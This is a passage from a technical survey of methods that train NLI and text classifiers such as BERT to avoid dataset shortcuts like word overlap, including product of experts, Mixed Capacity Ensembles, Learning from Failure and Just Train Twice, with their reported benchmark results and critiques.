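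Differences in training code can change HANS accuracy by more than the gain from debiasing. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned plain BERT-base with two programs. One version averaged 54% on HANS and the other 69%, which is as good as the debiased model. Their MNLI scores were almost the same. We therefore learn very little from comparing a debiased model from one paper with a plain model from another. Sanh and colleagues and Modarressi and colleagues each compare models within their own set-up, so their agreement is reasonable evidence that the method helps.

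### Adding ordinary training back

The cross-entropy variant recovers some of the lost accuracy by adding a fraction of the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

In the first section's worked example, product of experts initially pushes the main model about twenty times as hard on the counterexample as on the biased example. The variant adds 0.20 to both pushes, which lowers the ratio to about five to one. The main model still learns mostly from the counterexample, but it learns more from the biased one than before.

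On MNLI this recovers two of the three lost points. Accuracy on HANS entailments returns almost to normal, while accuracy on non-entailments falls from 56.4% to 41.4%. Overall HANS accuracy is 67.9%, less than a point below product of experts alone. Raising $\alpha$ further increases MNLI accuracy and lowers HANS accuracy. Sanh and colleagues compare the variant to annealing, which also moves the loss towards ordinary training, but gradually.

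On question answering, the variant is better in every respect. In SQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the passage. In the AddSent version, this sentence is chosen to fool existing models, while in AddOneSent it is chosen without reference to any model. The scores are F1.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
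| Plain BERT-base | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| TinyBERT alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| Product of experts + cross-entropy | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Training with product of experts alone lowers the SQuAD score by more than five points and barely improves performance on the misleading passages. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT picks up more useful information on this task, so removing all of it hurts performance. Matching a question's words to a passage is part of finding the answer.

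They also tested whether the method helps on data with different shortcuts by training on SNLI, an older inference dataset, and testing on seven other sets. Product of experts raised accuracy on SciTail, which is built from science questions, from 69.7% to 74.1%, and on a set about the roles of participants in events from 58.3% to 62.8%. It lowered accuracy on GLUE's diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3% and on the hard part of SNLI from 81.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy on the other three sets changed by little more than a point. Adding cross-entropy made both drops smaller, but they selected models, including the cross-entropy weight, using development data from each target set, which a developer who doesn't know where the model will fail would not have.

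### How large the proxy model can be

Sanh and colleagues then varied the size of the proxy model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the proxy grew, the main model's accuracy on HANS non-entailments kept rising for a while. Its MNLI accuracy fell slightly, then collapsed. With the largest proxy, the main model scored 97% on HANS non-entailments, 3% on HANS entailments and 28% on MNLI.

The 97% doesn't show generalisation, although the paper presents the result as stronger generalisation with lower in-distribution accuracy. A model with those two HANS scores answers "not entailment" almost every time, and its overall HANS accuracy is 50%. It has replaced the overlap shortcut with its opposite. Its MNLI score is below the 33% expected from random guessing.

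Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned the same small BERT models on MNLI without debiasing, and their results help explain the collapse. The model with about 41 million parameters reached 80% on MNLI, only four points below BERT-base, but 52% on HANS. It had learned much of the task but still followed word overlap. When such a model serves as the proxy, the examples it answers confidently and correctly include many that it solved by real inference, and the main model gets almost no training on them. The main model instead learns to correct the proxy's mistakes, which are few and unusual, and at test time it has to answer without the proxy.

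Xiong and colleagues give a formula that makes this more precise. If the main model minimises the product-of-experts loss perfectly, its probability for each label is proportional to the true probability divided by the proxy model's:

$$p_k \propto \frac{P(y=k \mid x)}{b_k}$$

Suppose that "entailment" is the correct label for a pair of sentences with probability 0.85, and there is only one other label. If the proxy model gives each label 0.5, the main model learns the correct 0.85. If the proxy model gives entailment 0.85, the two probabilities cancel and the main model learns 0.5. If the proxy model gives it 0.90, the main model's probability for entailment falls to 0.39, so it predicts the other label. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the main model predicts the less probable label exactly when the proxy model gives the more probable one more than its true probability.

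A proxy model that performed the task perfectly would therefore leave the main model scoring at chance. A score below chance suggests that the largest proxy model was also overconfident on the training data. That would be unsurprising, since it had been trained on each example three times and a larger network can memorise more of them.

Size alone does not cause the collapse. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) also used BERT models of different sizes with product of experts, but trained them only on MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise. They tested the main model on MNLI and on a challenge set of non-entailment pairs with the same word overlap. The table compares their results with those of Bhargava and colleagues, who trained models of the same sizes on all of MNLI.

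| Model | Parameters (millions) | Alone, trained on all of MNLI: MNLI / HANS | As proxy, trained on full-overlap pairs: main model's MNLI / challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 / 50.0 | 80.0 / 45.3 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3 / 52.3 | 80.7 / 43.0 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4 / 51.1 | 82.0 / 40.7 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 / 52.0 | 82.0 / 36.8 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 / 69.0 | 82.7 / 37.8 |

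Without a proxy model, the main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 28.6% on the challenge set. Every proxy model helped, and MNLI accuracy was still 82.7% with BERT-base as the proxy, which is larger than any model in Sanh and colleagues' sweep. Nearly all the full-overlap pairs are entailments, so training on them does little to make a large model learn anything beyond that. The result depends on how much of the real task the proxy model learns, and limiting its size is one way to keep that low.

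The best size also depends on the shortcut. BERT-tiny worked best for full overlap in MNLI, while BERT-base worked best for cues in FEVER claims. Zhao and colleagues chose between them by checking a challenge set for each shortcut, which requires knowing the shortcut. Without that knowledge, a collapse like the one at 41 million parameters is still easy to notice because it shows on ordinary MNLI data, but choosing between 4 and 11 million parameters is harder. All four small models score close to 50% on HANS by themselves, so even that challenge set can't show which has learned less of the task.

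### Separating shortcuts from real inference

Even TinyBERT gets some examples right without relying on a shortcut, so Modarressi and colleagues argue that ignoring every example the proxy model gets right wastes training data. Their alternative measures how much each input word influences the predictions of the proxy and main models. If the two models rely on the same words, the example gets the product-of-experts loss, and if they rely on different words, it gets mostly ordinary training. With TinyBERT as the proxy model, this scored 82.8% on MNLI and 68.1% on HANS, compared with 81.1% and 68.0% for product of experts alone. In the same experiments, the simpler cross-entropy variant scored higher on MNLI (83.3%) but lower on HANS (66.6%).

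Jeon and colleagues keep TinyBERT, the 4-million-parameter model, but add a second step. They found that classifiers answering yes-or-no questions detect bias better, so they train one small classifier for each label. Training for the contradiction classifier gives more weight to contradictions that are easy for TinyBERT and to examples of other labels that are hard for it, so that the classifier learns the cues for contradiction and not those for the other labels. The classifiers' combined output then replaces TinyBERT's in product of experts with cross-entropy.

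This reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments was 51.8%, compared with 41.4% for Sanh and colleagues' cross-entropy variant, while accuracy on entailments was only one point lower than that variant's. On PAWS, Jeon and colleagues list 46.4% for Sanh and colleagues' method and 58.1% for their own, both below the score from always answering "not a duplicate".

*DBR* (2025) limits the proxy model even further. The proxy is a simple network trained for one epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and its input is only the words in each text that are most strongly associated with a label.

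### What remains inside the main model

A main model that stops following a shortcut may still represent it. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier on BERT's representations of MNLI pairs to predict whether all the hypothesis words appear in the premise. They scored how much the representations help compress the yes-or-no answers, with a higher score meaning the answers are easier to extract. Plain fine-tuned BERT scored 3.2. Product of experts with TinyBERT scored 3.6, even though it raised accuracy on the matching HANS non-entailments from 38.9% to 63.5%. A version of example reweighting with TinyBERT did best on HANS, at 75.3%, and scored 4.8.

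In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the models that did better on challenge sets also tended to represent the shortcut more clearly, and strengthening the reweighting made overlap even easier to detect. One plausible reason is that a model must recognise overlap to treat overlapping pairs differently. Mendelson and Belinkov note that this isn't necessarily harmful, since information about negation, for example, is useful for inference. But it means that these methods change how the main model uses a shortcut without removing the shortcut from its representations, so training a new classifier on those representations could bring the shortcut back.

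## Training the biased model and the main model together

Freezing the proxy model fixes in advance what the main model is trained to ignore, including any real inference that the proxy has learned. Some methods therefore train the two models at the same time, so that each can adjust to what the other has learned.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) developed one such method, Mixed Capacity Ensembles (MCE), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They first tried to reuse a bias-aware version of product of experts that they had introduced the year before. They trained a low-capacity proxy model by itself, froze it and trained the main model in a product with it. The results were always poor and sometimes close to random guessing. Their proxy models have at most half the main model's parameters but do well on the task by themselves. This lets them capture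 many kinds of shortcut, but they also learn far more than the shortcut, as the larger proxies in Sanh and colleagues' capacity sweep probably did.

### The joint loss

In MCE, each model gives every label $k$ a positive score, $h_k$ for the main model and $l_k$ for the proxy. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of training examples with label $k$. The combined prediction $e_k$, the proxy's own prediction $b_k$ and the main model's own prediction $p_k$ are

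$$e_k \propto \pi_k\,h_k\,l_k, \qquad b_k \propto \pi_k\,l_k, \qquad p_k \propto \pi_k\,h_k$$

The label frequencies are a separate factor because the product would otherwise count them twice. With $c$ as the correct label, both models train on the loss

$$L = -\log e_c \;-\; w\,\log b_c, \qquad w = 0.2$$

The first term of the loss falls as the two models' combined prediction improves. The second, which has a small weight, falls as the proxy's own prediction improves. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but both terms fall only if the proxy learns it. The main model has to learn any pattern too complex for the proxy. At test time, only the main model's prediction $p_k$ is used.

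This division depends on the two models differing in size. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both, the results were often worse than with no debiasing. The model that replaced the smaller one often matched or beat the main model on in-distribution data, which suggests that it had also learned complex patterns.

### Why the models must be conditionally independent

The extra term alone does little to make the biased model learn the whole cue. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that points to the right one 90% of the time, which is odds of nine to one. The two models can each give odds of three to one, which multiply to nine to one. The loss is then barely higher than if the biased model had learned the whole cue, and the main model still relies on the cue.

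Clark and colleagues therefore require the two models' features to be conditionally independent given the label. This means that, among examples with the same label, the proxy's features carry no information about the main model's. If $x_h$ and $x_l$ are the features of the main model and the proxy, then

$$P(y \mid x_h, x_l) \;\propto\; P(x_h, x_l \mid y)\,P(y) \;=\; P(x_h \mid y)\,P(x_l \mid y)\,P(y) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid x_h)\,P(y \mid x_l)}{P(y)}$$

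The first step applies Bayes' rule, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule to each model's features and drops the terms that do not depend on $y$. If independence holds, multiplying two separately correct predictions and dividing by the label frequency gives the correct joint prediction.

MCE uses this result in reverse by forcing the ensemble to combine two separately fitted predictions in this way, so that overlapping features make the combined prediction worse. Each model ends in a small linear classifier. For every batch of training examples, Clark and colleagues refit each classifier to predict the labels from its own model's features, with a small penalty on large weights. They then use the joint loss to update the layers below, with a gradient that accounts for how the refitted classifiers would change as those layers change.

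Refitting rules out the split in the example, because a classifier that has access to the cue will give its full odds of nine to one. If both models have the cue, the product gives odds of 81 to one, which is far too confident. The average losses are:

| Which model uses the cue | Combined probability of the indicated label | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at three to one each (ruled out by refitting) | 0.90 | 0.405 |
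| Both, at nine to one each | 0.99 | 0.517 |
| Main model only | 0.90 | 0.464 |
| Proxy model only | 0.90 | 0.390 |

Overconfidence pushes one of the models to stop using the cue, and because the proxy's own loss has a weight of only 0.2, the training loss rises less if the main model is the one that stops.

### Results of Mixed Capacity Ensembles

Clark and colleagues tested MCE on text and images. In their synthetic data, a colour pattern matches the label of a handwritten digit in 90% of training images and is random at test time. In the visual question answering data (VQA-CP), the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What color is..." is "white" in training and "black" at test time. The animal test set contains photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land. In the next table, the "shifted"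 columns give accuracy on data where the shortcut fails.

| Task | Ordinary training, shifted | MCE, shifted | MCE without refitting, shifted | Ordinary / MCE, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured background | 67.8 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 95.5 / 93.9 |
| Digits, coloured patch | 58.5 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 90.3 / 86.7 |
| Digits, coloured stripes | 88.8 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 94.7 / 93.7 |
| MNLI, hard for a hypothesis-only model | 75.6 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 84.3 / 83.3 |
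| MNLI, tested on HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 84.3 / 83.3 |
| Visual question answering | 57.7 | 68.4 | 59.1 | 77.0 / 74.0 |
| Animal photographs | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 90.7 / 90.1 |

On entailment, the main model is BERT-base, and the proxy compares the words in the two sentences but ignores word order. MCE raises HANS accuracy by 3.4 points and lowers MNLI accuracy by one point. Product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT raises HANS accuracy about twice as much but lowers MNLI accuracy by three points. MCE also gains two points on its set of hard MNLI examples, while Sanh and colleagues' product of experts gained nothing on a similar set. MCE's gains on HANS and the hard examples are each a little under half those of the bias-aware models that Clark and colleagues treat as upper bounds.

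On the text tasks, the independence constraint adds only 0.3 points on the hard examples and 0.2 on HANS. It helps most on visual question answering, though by less than the table suggests, because the version without refitting rose from 59.1% to 65.4% accuracy when Clark and colleagues lowered $w$ to 0.1. On the animal photographs, the constraint slightly hurt performance, which they suspect happened because the model's near-perfect training accuracy left the refitted classifiers with no sensible optimum.

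Another ablation refitted the classifiers but treated them as constants when computing the gradient. This scored 62.2% on HANS, worse than leaving out the refitting. Replacing the refitting with an adversarial penalty for dependence between the models gave 63.0%.

Visual question answering also shows that simple patterns can be legitimate. The answer to a "How many" question is a number whatever the picture shows, but MCE may assign that knowledge to the proxy and then discard it. For this task, Clark and colleagues use the proxy at test time to rule out answers to which it gives a very low probability. Without this step, accuracy is 66.1% for MCE and 37.3% for the version without refitting at $w = 0.2$.

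They tuned the method on development sets from the same shifted distributions as the test sets, so the tuning used some information about the shortcut. To limit this, they used $w = 0.2$ for every task and did no tuning on HANS. It is encouraging that one weight works across such different tasks, but the results also depend on the proxy's architecture. For the animal photographs, a proxy attached after the network's first block worked best, and one attached after the third block gave negative results. For entailment, they found no improvement with a proxy attached to layer 3 or layer 6 of BERT. A developer who does not know the shortcut has no shifted data to guide these choices.

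### Learning from Failure

The two models can have the same architecture if something other than size keeps one of them biased. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use the loss function to keep one model biased.

They first ask when a shortcut does harm. In one dataset of coloured digits, colour and digit nearly always go together. A network trained on it to recognise the digit reached 50% accuracy on data without this correlation, compared with 96% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When they trained a network to recognise the colour instead, the same correlation did almost no damage (99.97% against 100%). They call the first case malignant bias and the second benign, and conclude that a correlated feature misleads a network only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. In the malignant case, the loss on biased examples drops quickly towards zero,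 while the loss on counterexamples rises at first and falls only later.

To keep the proxy in this early state, they train it with generalised cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-b_c^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{GCE}} = b_c^{\,q}\;\nabla L_{\text{CE}}$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $b_c^{\,q}$, which is small when the proxy gives the correct label a low probability. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.7$ and the probabilities from the first section's worked example, the size of the gradient on the correct logit shrinks from 0.98 to 0.06 for a counterexample with $b_c = 0.02$, but stays at about 0.05 for a biased example with $b_c = 0.95$. Training therefore does little to correct the proxy's mistakes.

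The main model trains at the same time on ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

$$W = \frac{-\log b_c}{-\log b_c - \log p_c}$$

When the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, the biased example has a weight of 0.04 and the counterexample 0.78. Once the main model gives both correct labels a probability of 0.90, the weights are 0.33 and 0.97. Unlike the weights from a frozen proxy, these change as the main model trains, and the biased examples regain some influence as it learns them.

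On coloured digits with 99% biased examples, this raised accuracy on uncorrelated data from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the proxy with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, so the whole gain depended on the modified loss. A proxy trained the ordinary way classifies about half of the counterexamples correctly, so its predictions no longer reflect only the shortcut.

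All of their experiments use images, and later tests of the method on text gave conflicting results. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports slightly better worst-group accuracy for this method than for ordinary training on MNLI (70.2% against 67.9%) and on CivilComments (58.8% against 57.4%), after tuning with group labels. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut.

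Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods in *Change is Hard* and got much worse results for Learning from Failure. Without group labels for training or tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 57.3% on MNLI, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training, and 42.2% on CivilComments, compared with 63.2%. The missing labels are only part of the reason, because the method still did worse when they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, scoring 63.6% against 66.8% on MNLI and 51.0% against 63.7% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy on MNLI was nine points below that of ordinary training, so it had also learned the task less well. A full-size pretrained model may learn real inference too quickly for generalised cross-entropy to confine it to shortcuts, but neither comparison tests this explanation.

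### A biased predictor inside the main model

The biased model can be part of the main model. Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, attach a small classifier to the third of BERT-base's twelve layers. It adds about 0.5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Earlier research found that BERT's lower layers mainly encode words and syntax, which the known shortcuts rely on.

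The classifier gives each word's representation an attention weight and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Ghaddar and colleagues use its output in two ways:

- They add random noise to the third-layer representations in proportion to the attention weights, so the layers above receive a degraded version of the words that the shallow classifier relies on most.
- They multiply the main model's loss on an example by $1-b_c$ if the shallow classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.8. All other examples keep their full weight.

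The main model also reweights the shallow classifier's training. If the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight in the shallow classifier's loss. This discourages the shallow classifier from learning examples that are still hard for the main model. One pair from the MNLI development set matches a sentence about a man whose knees were bothering him with "He was in tip-top condition". The shallow classifier gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77 without reweighting and about zero with it. With reweighting, the main model gave that label a probability of 0.67.

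| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| Without reweighting the main model | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Without reweighting the shallow classifier | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

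The 71.2% on HANS is higher than anything Utama and colleagues or Sanh and colleagues reached with a frozen proxy, while the 83.2% on MNLI lies within the range of their scores. Most of the HANS gain seems to come from the method, since the version that adds only noise scores 62.8% in the same set-up. Without that result, the comparison would be doubtful, because the plain BERT scores match those in earlier papers and training code alone can shift HANS accuracy by many points. PAWS accuracy rises by 13 points but remains far below the roughly 70% that always answering "not a duplicate" would score.

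Reweighting the shallow classifier helps by making it less accurate. The share of training examples it gets right with high confidence falls from 23% to 18% on MNLI and from 28% to 16% on FEVER. By contrast, Utama and colleagues' selection rules lead to heavy down-weighting of more than half the data. Ghaddar and colleagues used the challenge sets to choose their settings, although they used one configuration for all three tasks and found that layers 3 and 4 worked about equally well.

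In *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked the assumption about lower layers by training a classifier on every layer of a BERT model for QQP. They tested each classifier on question pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and on pairs where it gives the wrong one. The lowest five layers did only slightly worse than the higher ones when overlap gave the right answer, but much worse when it gave the wrong one. Lower layers therefore contain the overlap shortcut and less of what is needed to overcome it.

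Their own method adds a low layer's representation to the top layer's during training and removes it at test time, so training puts less pressure on the top layer to encode what the low layer already supplies. They argue that the best low layer is the one with the largest accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair, but measuring that gap requires knowing the shortcut.

### Joint training compared with a frozen proxy

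The gains above come from different papers, so they do not show whether joint training itself helps. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) ran a joint method, minimax training, and Sanh and colleagues' frozen small model in the same set-up. In minimax training, an auxiliary model learns weights for the training examples that raise the main model's loss, while the main model is trained to lower it.

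| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 84.9 / 62.4 | 88.4 / 55.9 | 90.2 / 33.8 |
| Frozen small model | 83.8 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 62.1 | 88.3 / 53.2 |
| Minimax training | 83.5 / 72.4 | 85.3 / 62.6 | 87.9 / 53.8 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 / 75.6 | 87.8 / 68.7 | 89.8 / 56.9 |

Minimax training is about half a point better on each challenge set and slightly worse on each in-distribution set, but these differences are within the variation between runs. The comparison provides no evidence that simultaneous training is an advantage in itself, though it does not include MCE or Ghaddar and colleagues' method.

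Korakakis and colleagues also object that auxiliary models add computation and settings to tune, and can destabilise training if they learn at a different pace from the main model. Their own method, interpolated learning, still uses TinyBERT, but only to sort examples by whether it gets them right. For each example TinyBERT gets right, the main model trains on a mixture of that example's representation and the representation of a randomly chosen example with the same label that TinyBERT gets wrong. The original example always makes up at least half of the mixture. This dilutes the shortcut without down-weighting any data, which may be why in-distribution accuracy hardly falls.

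### Screening the updates of a single model

EDGE (Enhanced Debiased Gradient Extraction) dispenses with the second model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compute two gradients of the same model at each training step: the ordinary gradient $G$ and the generalised cross-entropy gradient $\hat G$, which emphasises examples that the model already finds easy. Simply removing the direction of $\hat G$ from $G$ disrupted training, because easy examples also teach the task. They therefore treat the direction midway between the two gradients as useful learning and only the remainder of $\hat G$ as bias:

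$$B = \frac{G}{|G|}+\frac{\hat G}{|\hat G|}, \qquad G_{\text{bias}} = \hat G - \frac{\langle \hat G, B\rangle}{\langle B, B\rangle}\,B, \qquad G_{\text{EDGE}} = G - \alpha\,G_{\text{bias}}$$

This turns out to be a mild form of example reweighting. Both gradients add up contributions from the same examples, and $\hat G$ multiplies each contribution by $p_c^{\,q}$. Substituting this into the formulas gives each example the weight

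$$1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{|\hat G|}{|G|}-p_c^{\,q}\right)$$

Li and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 worked best on synthetic data. At 0.5, an example that the model gets right with certainty still counts at least three quarters as much as one it gets completely wrong. Under example reweighting, the ratio in the first section's worked example was about one to twenty.

Li and colleagues present EDGE as a way to fine-tune large models such as Qwen3 and Llama 4, but their text experiments use the much smaller RoBERTa-base and GPT-2. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In one test, they added "!!" to some SNLI hypotheses, mostly in entailment examples. EDGE raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 77.4% and GPT-2's from 64.2% to 65.0%.

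With natural shortcuts, the gains were smaller. After training on ordinary SNLI, RoBERTa's HANS accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.2% and GPT-2's from 58.5% to 60.0%. On the two hard MNLI sets, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The changes were small, as the weight formula would suggest, and Li and colleagues don't report the variation between runs needed to judge them. The method did far better on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background predicts the type of bird. Full fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 with EDGE raised worst-group accuracy there from 62.2% to 85.5%, compared with 65.6% for Learning from Failure.

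## Training again on the examples a first run got wrong

The methods covered so far feed a biased model's probabilities or gradients into the training of the main model. A simpler approach keeps only a list of the training examples that a first model got wrong, then trains on those examples again or more often. It needs no new loss function, and almost any classifier can serve as the first model.

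### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, use a model's training history to choose the examples for further training. An example is forgettable if the model classifies it correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later, or never classifies it correctly. Counterexamples to the shortcut should be common among forgettable examples, because updates on the far more numerous biased examples keep moving the model back towards the shortcut.

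They made three lists of forgotten examples for MNLI, each with a different model. A bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order, selected 63,390 training examples, about 16% of the total. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads each sentence in both directions, selected 46,740, and BERT-base selected 17,748. Weaker models forget more examples, which is one reason to use them.

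The bag-of-words model's list of forgettable examples is shorter than its accuracy would suggest. The model is right on 64% of the MNLI development set, so it would make about 140,000 mistakes on unseen data the size of the training set. Its list has only 63,390 examples. Any example it gets wrong at the last check counts as forgettable, so it must have been right on at least 84% of its training data at that point. Even this simple model had memorised many examples, and the list leaves out any counterexamples among them. Utama and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only examples outside the proxy model's training sample.

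Even so, the known shortcuts disappear or reverse within the bag-of-words list. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measure word overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Overlap averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs across MNLI, but 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for other pairs on the list. Words such as "not" and "never" appear in the hypothesis of 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other examples across MNLI, but 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other examples on the list.

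### The second round of fine-tuning

They then fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs on all of MNLI, followed by three more at a lower learning rate on only the forgettable examples. With the bag-of-words list, HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on 63,390 randomly chosen examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so the choice of examples accounts for nearly all of the gain.

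The table compares the three lists and shows what happened when BERT trained only on a list, without the first round on the full data.

| Model that made the list | Full data, then the list: MNLI / HANS | The list only: MNLI / HANS | Random examples only, same number: MNLI / HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.1 / 70.5 | 68.2 / 55.4 | 79.9 / 51.8 |
| BiLSTM | 82.9 / 70.4 | 66.7 / 54.0 | 78.8 / 51.3 |
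| BERT-base | 83.0 / 68.9 | 49.6 / 37.9 | 74.7 / 50.8 |

BERT's own list gave the smallest gain after full training. An equally small sample from the bag-of-words list still did significantly better, so the size of BERT's list doesn't explain the difference.

Training on a list alone works badly. With BERT's own list, MNLI accuracy was 25 points below that of a random set of the same size, and HANS accuracy was below the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. This is probably because the lists contain too few ordinary examples to teach the task, and because the shortcuts in them either don't predict the label or predict the wrong one. BERT's list probably also has the highest share of wrong labels, since a strong model rarely fails on its own training data for other reasons. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) contains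 a similar result for MNLI. Training on only the hardest examples gave an average accuracy of 17.5%, about half of what random guessing would score, compared with 69.4% for a random subset. If the model is first trained on all the data, the same kind of examples can offset a shortcut without having to teach the whole task.

Much of the gain from the second round may come from BERT becoming less ready to answer "entailment" rather than from a better grasp of sentence structure. Before that round, BERT could already separate HANS entailments from non-entailments to some extent, but only with a very high probability threshold for answering "entailment". Afterwards, the best threshold was 0.5.

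On QQP, the bag-of-words list raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, with a standard deviation of five points, and lowered QQP accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%. The PAWS score is still well below the accuracy of always giving the same answer. FEVER-Symmetric accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.0%, and accuracy on ordinary FEVER data rose by one point.

The second round of training also helped larger models. Without it, BERT-large scored 70.6% on HANS, the same as BERT-base scored with it. XLNet-large, a stronger pretrained model, improved from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS, from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS, and from 68.8% to 75.3% on FEVER-Symmetric.

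The method did not improve results on every challenge set. With the bag-of-words list, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found no gain on MNLI-hard, on a set of stress tests or on adversarially written inference data. They improved on MNLI-hard only by making a new list with a BiLSTM given only the hypothesis, which raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%. But choosing that model requires knowing that the cue is in the hypothesis.

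### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice replaces the training history with a single check and trains the final model in one run. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues describe it in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train an identification model in the ordinary way for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect every training example that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda$ times.

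If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the final model minimises

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

This procedure adds two settings, the number of epochs $T$ and the weight $\lambda$. $T$ must be small enough that the identification model still makes mistakes. The best values for both MNLI and CivilComments were $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 6$. The procedure keeps the easy examples in training throughout, unlike the second round on forgettable examples.

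On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, and average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, still did better on MNLI.

A later comparison supports only half of this result. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They also tested class balancing, which samples every label equally often without identifying a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

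| Training | MNLI, original | MNLI, retest | CivilComments, original | CivilComments, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Class balancing | – | 68.0 | – | 67.5 |

The gain on MNLI disappears in the retest, possibly because of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's weights. Liu and colleagues got their best MNLI result by training the identification model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the final model with AdamW, the usual choice for BERT. Idrissi and colleagues used AdamW for their text models. BERT learns faster with AdamW, so two epochs may leave a smaller and less useful error set. If this explains the lost gain, the method depends on the choice of optimiser, which has little to do with its basic idea.

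The gain on CivilComments survives, but class balancing does equally well.

### What the error set contains

An analysis of the error sets in *Just Train Twice* helps explain both results. In MNLI, the worst group is neutral examples with a negation word in the hypothesis. The error set contains 67.1% of this group, but the group makes up only 2.2% of the error set, about twice its 1.0% share of the training data.

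These figures imply that the error set covers about 30% of the training data, or some 60,000 examples, of which about 1,300 belong to the worst group. The identification model was right about 70% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the proxy models of Utama and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues. With a weight of six, the error set makes up nearly three quarters of the examples the final model trains on.

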